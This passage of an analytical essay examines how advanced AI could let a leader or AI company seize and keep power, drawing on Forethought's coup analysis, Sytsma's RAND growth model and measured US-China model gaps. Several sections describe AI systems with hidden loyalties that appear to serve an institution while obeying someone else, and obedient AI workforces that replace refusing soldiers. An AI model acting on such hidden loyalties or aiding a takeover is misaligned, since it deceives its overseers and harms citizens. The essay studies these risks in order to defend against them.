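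Whether this was a punishment for overreaching depends on which side was overreaching. Anthropic was trying to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which could help a head of state take power unlawfully. In the department's view, a private company that can decide what the army's software will do has power that no voter gave it. The majority judges thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department needed. A government strong enough to punish the head of an AI company may also be strong enough to remove the limits the company places on the government's conduct.

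Courts may also be least willing to intervene when the danger is greatest. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court at an earlier stage weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against judges managing the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict", and would not lightly override the department. An ambitious leader in charge of military AI might benefit from the same deference.

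The department could remove Claude without giving up AI models because other companies sold them too. If a single company supplied the armed forces and nobody else's systems were nearly as good, the government would weaken its own defences by punishing that company. It could take the company over instead, but it would need people who could run the systems and check whose orders the systems followed.

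### The people rulers have needed

Recent events in South Korea show how much a leader can depend on subordinates. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have legislators dragged out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers did not drag them out, and within hours 190 of the 300 legislators voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

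Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. They argue that a small group or a single person might not need these people if AI systems could do the same jobs. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as military research, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots.

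Automation could weaken the punishers most directly through a workforce of AI systems that obey one person. Such systems would replace soldiers who refuse orders, officials who leak documents and workers who strike. They could also replace the ruler's own supporters, who have often been best placed to overthrow a ruler.

Automation could greatly improve a leader's odds. Suppose a takeover needs the active help of 20 people, each with a 90 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 help is about 12 per cent. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all help is about 59 per cent, which is above the 44 per cent threshold in the earlier model with a discount factor of 0.9. Real people watch what others do, so they may all join a takeover that seems to be winning or desert one that seems to be failing. But a leader who needs fewer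 people still has fewer chances of meeting someone who refuses.

Forethought does not assume that AI systems will be this obedient by default. It expects public pressure for military and government systems to follow the law, but gives several reasons it might fail. Leaders have legitimate authority and can ask for obedient systems without revealing a plan to seize power. It is hard to specify what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war or another emergency, a government might also deploy systems before anyone had settled such questions.

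AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company would be most likely to create them. This would undermine partners who still existed and wanted to resist. A defence ministry might believe its army could stop a takeover, and discover only during the takeover that the army obeyed the leader. Auditors and regulators would face a similar problem if they used compromised systems to inspect other systems.

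Hidden loyalties in AI systems are a less certain danger than the loss of human workers. Forethought acknowledges that the deception researchers had trained into AI systems by 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that secretly compromising a prominent system would have been very difficult. Detection methods should also improve. Much therefore depends on whether the people looking for hidden loyalties have AI as good as that of the people who might create them.

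Exclusive access to the most capable AI systems would also weaken the opponents who could once match a ruler's advisers. Past rulers could hire brilliant generals and lawyers, but so could legislatures, opposition parties and foreign governments. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. If only a few people could use those copies, a court or an opposition party might always be outmaneuvered.

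A small group might also hide how capable its systems were. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, no law required a company to disclose what its internal models could do. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have since started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. That should help outsiders ask better questions, but these published procedures do not give an up-to-date account of what a company can do.

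### Rivals, audits and shared access

AI could also strengthen people trying to stop a takeover. A rival company with comparable systems could examine a suspicious product, a legislature could get strategic advice as good as the president's, and an army with its own AI could fight back. Forethought agrees that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to these capabilities. It therefore matters a great deal how close rival developers' capabilities are.

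Forethought thinks the risk of someone seizing power would be much greater with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several equally capable companies, because a head of state could buy obedient systems from any of them. Competition would restrain the company heads more than it would restrain the head of state, their biggest customer, who might even choose the supplier with the fewest scruples.

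AI systems might also be better than people at refusing unlawful orders, because nobody can threaten an AI soldier's family or offer it a promotion. Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how their models should behave, and to have independent groups test whether the models follow them. But copies of one system are likely to share its faults. If 1,000 human soldiers each have a 20 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, about 200 will probably refuse, whereas if 1,000 copies of one AI system all make the same choice, with a 20 per cent chance of refusing, there is an 80 per cent chance that none will refuse.

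Buying military AI from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends, should reduce that danger. Suppose each of four suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly controlled by someone who wants power, and a takeover needs the systems of at least three. If a different person controls each compromised supplier, a takeover is very unlikely to succeed. Even if one person controls all the compromised suppliers, the chance that at least three are compromised is only about 0.4 per cent, provided the risks are independent.

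But having four suppliers instead of one also raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 10 to about 34 per cent. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Multiple suppliers therefore protect a country only if the loyal systems, or the people who command them, are ready to intervene.

Forethought also proposes that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. But some of these capabilities are dangerous, and a company has good reasons not to give everyone a system that can find ways into military computers. It could instead share such a system only with a legislature's own experts or a separate government agency, but that group would be small enough for a leader to pressure.

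Some companies have begun to open themselves to this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic has a goal, non-binding by its own description, of keeping a central record of all its critical AI development and using AI to search it for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. Such a record could expose an executive who tried to change a model's loyalties, but only if someone other than the executives could read it. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as accepting outside evaluators who work inside the company.

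A leader on the way to seizing power could cancel many of these protections. Forethought admits this but answers that no one person could cancel some of them, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the software. It adds that leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity, so protections could work by preventing such an opportunity. Powerful people would also have good reason to support these protections while none of them knew who would end up ahead. That reason will weaken once one of them is fairly sure of winning, which is a good reason to settle the rules early.

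### One captured country among several powers

These protections are all domestic, so a leader could defeat them all in one country while other great powers remained independent. If a president of the United States, or the head of an American AI company, used AI to take permanent control of the American government, China would still have its own AI developers and nuclear weapons, and European countries their own governments and armies. The world would still be multipolar by the usual definition, even though no American court, voter or soldier could punish the ruler.

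Forethought warns that this might not last if the captured country led the world in AI. Very rapid progress could let that country dominate every other, which would in effect turn a domestic coup into a global one. If progress were slower or rivals were closer, the ruler would still have to deal with foreign governments.

Foreign governments would have to impose heavy penalties to deter the takeover by themselves. If sanctions cut the leader's payoff after success from 5 a round to 4.5, the chance of success at which a takeover becomes worthwhile rises only from 44 to 51 per cent. To deter a leader who was certain to succeed at home, they would have to push the payoff below about 2.8, a cut of more than two-fifths.

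A rival great power would be the strongest potential punisher, but it probably wouldn't want to punish a leader for seizing power. The Chinese government might retaliate if the United States under such a leader attacked it or threatened Taiwan, but it has never made its relations with other countries depend on whether they hold free elections. It might even prefer an American ruler who could make deals without Congress's approval. Such a rival would restrain the ruler's foreign policy but do little for Americans.

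Democratic allies would have a better motive to punish the ruler, because they would have reason to fear that others would follow the example, and their own voters might demand a response. But many rely on the United States for defence, and some would by then rely on American AI to run their factories and hospitals. The ruler could offer to keep providing both to any government that recognised the new regime.

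Countries that supply parts of the chip industry have more specific leverage. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Withholding the machines or the chips would slow the ruler's growth but not switch off the data centres and robots the ruler already had, so it would work best soon after a takeover, or as a threat beforehand. Taiwan would find it very hard to threaten the country it depends on for protection.

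If the captured country were smaller, outsiders could hurt its ruler far more easily, but they would have less at stake. The ruler might also find a foreign protector, as Niger's junta did, and several governments might compete to protect a ruler who had advanced AI.

Foreign governments would have the strongest reason to act if they expected to be next. A takeover that seemed purely domestic might bring little more than protests, whereas one that looked like the first step towards world domination could unite governments that otherwise disagreed. A careful ruler would therefore try to reassure them, perhaps by sharing technology or accepting limits on the armed forces. Those concessions would protect other countries for as long as they kept enough power to enforce them, but wouldn't help the ruler's own citizens unless some foreign government insisted on it and was willing to make sacrifices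 for it.

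## Economic models of whether a lead grows or shrinks

Foreign governments can punish a leader only while they have enough economic weight to do it. Most technological leads have shrunk as other countries copied the leading one. In a Forethought piece on whether one country could outgrow all the others, Tom Davidson suggests that a lead in AI might grow instead.

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A country that grew three points faster than its rivals for 20 years would multiply the size of its economy relative to theirs by about 1.8, which would not put it beyond punishment. The models discussed here produce far larger effects because they assume that AI can replace human labour almost everywhere.

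### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries both grow at that rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson's argument is that AI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more workers, which produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, and the bigger country would grow faster. The piece illustrates this with the equation

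Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy is growing at a rate of k times its current output.

Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, they neither trade nor copy each other, and k is 1/1200. At first the leader grows at 5 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 3.3 per cent. After 10 years their outputs are 120 and 60, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. Its share reaches 86 per cent after 18 years and 98 per cent after 19.8 years, when the outputs are 6,000 and about 118.

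Output in this equation becomes infinite in year 20, so the equation can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it. The leader's eventual share depends heavily on how soon that happens. The rest of the world reaches an output of 60, where the leader began, in year 10, and stays exactly ten years behind. If growth on both sides stopped accelerating at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, the leader's share would settle at 73 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it would settle at 95 per cent. Forethought accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the others far behind, but thinks the most advanced technology possible might double it in weeks.

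### Trade and self-sufficiency

Forethought's piece raises several objections to its own argument. One is that countries trade, so they grow as groups of trading partners. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it, since they produce the other 75 per cent. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

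Forethought thinks it quite possible that the country leading in AI will come to produce most of the world's output. It says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share is already 25 per cent, so it can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give 73 per cent. Britain's rise took several generations, though, and Britain never came close to producing half the world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

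Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States could not produce advanced chips without foreign machines, and would have to rediscover much of what the makers of those machines know. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the others. If its output doubled every year, the leader would regain its old level in about 19 months.

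That reasoning depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third of its old level while the others fell to half of theirs, each side would be left with 20 per cent of the original world total, and the leader would have lost its majority. The countries that make chips and chip-making machines would have a fair chance of losing less than the leader in such a split. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one, since the leader could build replacements first. It also suggests that a leader able to survive without trade could use that ability to negotiate deals that preserve its advantage.

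### Copying the leader

Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that technology diffuses from the leader to others. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model performed better when it did more computing before answering, made similar systems much easier to build.

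Suppose that, in the 60–40 example, copying lets the rest of the world close a fixed fraction of the gap between its growth rate and the leader's.

| Year | Leader's share with no copying | If copying closes half the difference in growth rates | If copying closes nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 18 | 86% | 72% | 62% |
| 19.8 | 98% | 86% | 64% |

Partial copying slows the leader's rise but does not stop it. The leader's share shrinks only if the others grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did.

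Forethought expects the technology to diffuse widely by default. Combining American AI with foreign workers and factories would bring large gains, so the first self-replicating robots would be spread around the world, and each generation would build the next in the same places. The American government could ban its companies from selling AI abroad, but this would make the country poorer in the short run and might lose the business to Chinese companies. Many Americans would also dislike keeping friendly democracies poor. Forethought therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, but so might an alliance of democracies that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

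The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that so much effort would be necessary. In a discussion of his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, and he has made a similar point in reply to Davidson. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual and foreign engineers still needed a year to take a product apart and copy it, the leader would make a century's worth of ordinary progress in that year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for cases like this, where technology speeds up but people and institutions do not.

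The foreign engineers would probably have AI as well, which weakens this reply. Copying is usually easier than inventing, because the copier starts with a working product, and there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation. The reply is strongest if the leader has AI that can do research by itself while everyone else still relies on people. If rivals are only slightly behind, or can buy access to the leader's systems, they might copy almost as fast as the leader invents.

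In his review, Kokotajlo also corrects a mistake in an argument he made in 2019. He had assumed that AI might change the world 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial revolution did. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world in the industrial era, so a lead of about four months to three years might be enough in the faster era. His mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If everyone has ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

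Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If a project instead gets 90 per cent of its new discoveries from public research, its rivals can use most of the same discoveries, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. In the copying example, where copying closes half the difference in growth rates, the leader's lead in time also shrinks, from ten years to one, even though its output rises from 1.5 times the others' to six times.

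He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leading project made much of the progress itself. He guesses that doing 30 per cent of the important research would probably be enough. The leader's share of all AI research may therefore matter more to the final-period argument than how many months ahead its best model is.

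### Space

A country might also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could capture the rest might increase its output enormously, unless it ran out of raw materials first. Forethought is unsure whether this would widen a lead. A country with 60 per cent of world output might only be able to claim 60 per cent of the new resources, particularly if other countries saw that letting it take everything would leave them helpless. Nobody knows whether being first would bring a larger share.

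Space could make a temporary lead permanent, however. Growth has to slow when technology approaches its limits, and countries that are behind can then catch up. But a country that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy while it had 90 per cent of world output would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. That would be close to a final period in the strict sense, because the other countries could no longer expect to recover the means to punish the leading country.

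### One company against the world

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for regulation that favors it or sabotaging its rivals. The company would then control almost all the world's high-quality intellectual work, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

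The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, which is far too much to buy. So the company would have to build capital that could make more of itself. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to 2⁹ × $1 trillion, or $512 trillion, and the company owns more than everyone else combined. If it doubles every year, the company has about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion.

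Even a yearly doubling of robot production is optimistic. *The industrial explosion* estimates that fully automated robot factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Robot production now takes about three years to double on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Forethought would bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI, and thinks it possible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

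According to a note added after publication, the nine months should start later, once AI systems have finished rapidly improving their own software. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so very fast doubling would be somewhat more plausible. Either way, the company would have to buy land, build factories and use a great deal of electricity while governments watched. It would gain industrial power that it could turn into military power, and Forethought expects that the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in.

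### A model with slower routes to dominance

Davidson's argument relies on growth that keeps accelerating. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asks whether a lead could widen without accelerating growth. Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of countries. A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that economic feedback widens over time, so that the follower is less and less able to compete.

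The model tracks three main gaps between the two sides. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much they use it. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in how much computing equipment they have to run it on. All three are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

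Each gap tends to close as the follower copies, buys or builds what it lacks. But the gaps also feed each other. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. With plenty of hardware, and once any initial head start is over, the two main equations are

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz.

Here a and b are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close if left alone. (Sytsma writes them as negative feedbacks.) The parameter β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. If a and b are both positive, the lead grows when

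βρ > ab.

With decay rates of 0.2, each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If both feedbacks are 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the decay rates' product of 0.04, and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's income, the logarithmic gap is split equally between technology and deployment, and investment adjusts quickly. After 20 years, the leader's income is 1.1 times the follower's with the weaker feedbacks and about 168 times with the stronger ones. Small differences in the parameters can therefore determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

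The strong-feedback figure is so large partly because the equations are linear in logarithms. Sytsma points out that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then.

A shortage of chips or electricity can widen the lead, because the leader can use its higher income to build more data centres, run more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more. With decay rates of 0.2 for technology and hardware, and with β at 0.3, this loop widens the lead if the parameter linking income to hardware exceeds 0.08. Sytsma treats that threshold as roughly equivalent to spending an extra 8 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure each year. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about 0.4 per cent of world output in late 2025, so widening the lead this way would require spending on something like a wartime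 scale unless AI learned a great deal from being used.

In the most dramatic case, a is negative, meaning a technology lead grows by itself. This could happen if AI did AI research and the side with better AI improved faster. The lead then widens whatever the other feedbacks are. Financial obstacles to investment affect how quickly a lead raises income, but if hardware is plentiful, they cannot make a growing lead shrink.

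### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. The table gives the position after 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Lead tends to shrink | Lead tends to grow but is below a hundredfold | Leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's |
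|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead shrinks, which is in about a fifth of runs in every row. It mainly makes a growing lead reach an extreme size sooner. In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, so the leader would have almost as much to fear from a follower as before.

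AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and 80 of the other 82 runs depended on reinvesting income in hardware. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

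### Why these percentages are not forecasts

The table's percentages, including the apparent chance of about 50 per cent that one side becomes a hundred times richer than the other, reflect the model's inputs as much as they reflect the world. Sytsma chose a range for each uncertain parameter and made every value within it equally likely. For the self-feedback of technology, the range runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero mean self-reinforcing progress, so 62.5 per cent of the range produces a growing lead by construction. Extending the range further below zero would have produced fewer extreme results, even without any new evidence about AI.

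The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a series of guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this improvement matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after others have copied what they can. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be 0.21, and about 41 per cent of the range would be positive.

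The other ranges also favour the leader. The feedbacks β and ρ can each take any value from 0 to 1, because there is no historical evidence to narrow them down. In nearly two-thirds of random draws, their product exceeds the largest product of decay rates that the chosen ranges allow. Unless a hardware shortage prevents it, the lead grows in those draws even without self-reinforcing AI progress. The draws also rest on the doubtful assumption that the parameters are independent. If rivals can easily copy the leader's technology, they can probably also learn quickly how to use it.

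The simulations are more useful for showing what the answer depends on. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of those, roughly 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500 or so did. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 20 per cent would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time instead of half the time. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the model produces this result only if the leader keeps enough of the benefit from leaking to the follower.

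The model has no third countries or alliances, and it includes trade only indirectly. It assumes that AI can do every job a person can, although Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is still possible without this assumption. It also assumes that the leader's AI systems work reliably and stay under control. Other countries might help the follower, so leaving them out could overstate the leader's advantage. It could also understate that advantage, because access to many foreign markets might help the leader.

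### When the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make after the leader's income had reached five times its own. What he calls full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies to slow its research and expansion. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Both resemble the economic punishments a government might impose on a country whose ruler had broken a promise. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

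| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When AI progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial that failed to prevent the hundredfold gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even early, strong denial prevented the gap only about a quarter of the time.

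These success rates are low partly because the responses were modest. The strong version of denial lowers the self-feedback of technology by 0.06, while the positive values of that feedback run up to 0.50, so in most runs the leader's progress was still self-reinforcing afterwards. The follower in the model cannot steal the leader's AI, sabotage its data centres or threaten war. The results suggest that a late trade embargo would probably fail against a leader whose AI was rapidly improving itself, but they provide little evidence about harsher measures.

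Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength, and that a weak early response does better than a strong late one. The results support this most clearly when AI progress is self-reinforcing. When it isn't, going from weak to strong denial triples the success rate even at a fivefold gap, and strong denial works about as well if it starts somewhat later. Partners would have time to find out what was happening and agree on a response if the leader were growing richer mainly by building data centres, but against self-improving AI they might have to act before they could prove that anyone had broken a promise.

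### Would a hundredfold gap end punishment?

Sytsma cautions that the model measures income, not political or military power. Still, a hundredfold income gap is enormous. A leader that spent 10 per cent of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output each year. If the two sides started out equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a gap that large.

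Ordinary economic sanctions would have very little effect at that point. Suppose the follower stops selling to the leader after previously selling it half of everything it makes. Those sales equal a quarter of the leader's income if the leader earns twice as much as the follower, a tenth if it earns five times as much, and half of one per cent if it earns a hundred times as much. In the earlier model, foreign governments had to cut a successful usurper's payoff by more than two-fifths to deter a takeover that was certain to succeed at home. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could not impose a loss close to that size unless it sold something the leader could not make or replace. A leader with that much more income and far better AI would probably have found replacements.

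A much larger economy does not necessarily stop a rival from doing harm, however. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and the United States still has to take North Korea's nuclear weapons seriously. But a much smaller economic gap might threaten a rival's weapons if it came with a large lead in technology. A summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* mentions the possibility that having twice a rival's output amounts to a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A hundredfold gap may therefore be more than a leader needs in some cases and too little in others.

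The time it takes to build up such a gap also affects when a leader would break a promise. In this example, each year is a round, δ is 0.9, the payoffs are the original ones, and the leader will be beyond punishment in ten years whatever anyone does. Breaking the promise now brings 5 this year, 1 a year until the ten years are up, and 5 a year after that. The discounted average is about 2.8 a year, slightly worse than the 3 from keeping the promise for ever. If the wait is only three years, breaking the promise now averages 4.3. In both cases the leader does better still by keeping the promise until it is beyond punishment and then breaking it, which averages 3.7 with a ten-year wait and 4.5 with a three-year one. If the route to dominance were slow, a selfish leader would therefore keep its promise for a while, which would give partners several years to take precautions.

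Both models are also about countries or blocs, whereas the final-period argument is about a person. We can't tell from the incomes of two blocs whether the head of the richer one has to answer to anyone. If the bloc is an alliance, its members could still punish each other. Forethought thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to do it together, using export controls against authoritarian countries. The American president would then have little to fear from the countries left behind, but would still depend on the allies whose economies had brought the bloc's share of world output above half.

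## Measured gaps between AI developers

Sytsma's simulations gave the leading side a head start of between 3 and 24 months. Measured leads in AI have mostly been in the lower half of that range. In 2026, most estimates given in months put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was smaller. These estimates describe models that outsiders can test, but a company head who wanted to seize power could use models that nobody outside the company had seen.

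### From test scores to months

Raw test scores are a poor way to compare models over several years. Good models eventually answer nearly every question on an old test, and early models answer almost none on a new one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the method comes from exam design, where the chance of a right answer depends on both the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a test is

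1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks. If D is 150, a model at 160 scores 73 per cent when s is 0.1 and 95 per cent when s is 0.3. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, looking for the values that best fit the scores it has, so a model need not have taken every test. The scale has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

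Epoch converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and measuring how long ago the best American model first exceeded its score by more than one point. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model scored 157.3 in Epoch's data as of 1 September. OpenAI had reached 156.2 on 5 February and 158.6 on 5 March, so by this measure Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out.

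The day before, the best Chinese model on the list was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.6, and the lag was 7.1 months. By 1 September no Chinese company had beaten Kimi K3, and the lag had grown back to 5.9 months. A lag measured this way drops when the follower releases a better model, then usually grows by a day each day until the next such release. Headlines about China catching up therefore tend to appear when the gap is smallest.

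The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The best models have been improving by about 14 points a year. The interval therefore covers more than four months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

### Seven months, four months and 2.7 per cent

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch data that run to about the end of 2025. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023. In April 2026, American government testers found a similar lag, with DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

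Epoch has separately compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure can't be compared directly with China's seven-month lag because it comes from a more lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap of 8 points also corresponds to about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

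Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models effectively closed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

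Arena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people choose the higher-rated model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings, 2.7 per cent, can't be interpreted this way because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing people's choices.

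Stanford and Epoch can both be right because they measure different things. Many of the questions people ask are easy enough for either country's best model to answer well, while Epoch's index gives more weight to difficult tests. In mid-March 2026, Epoch's scores put the best Chinese model on its list about ten points and seven months behind the best American one, though the list has no score for the ByteDance model. Even on a single scale, a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay, since seven months of progress on Epoch's index is about 8 points, or 5 per cent of a score of 160.

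Other percentages also don't show how long a Chinese developer would need to match what an American one can already do. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These figures suggest that Chinese models were catching up on some tests.

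### Kimi K3 and its successors

Some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that the American lead was over. The model beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked it third in the world, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

How far Kimi K3 lags depends heavily on the index. scaling01 estimated the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. In July, Artificial Analysis gave more than half the weight in its index to tasks for AI agents and fairly short coding problems. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, which matter more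 to a rival's ability to retaliate than web design does.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, and the gap on its index has grown. The July figures below come from its report. The September figures come from its announcement of a new version and a copy of its post in The Code. The December figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), in which the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng asks why American models are ahead again.

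| Date in 2026 | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| September | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) | 9 |
| December | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

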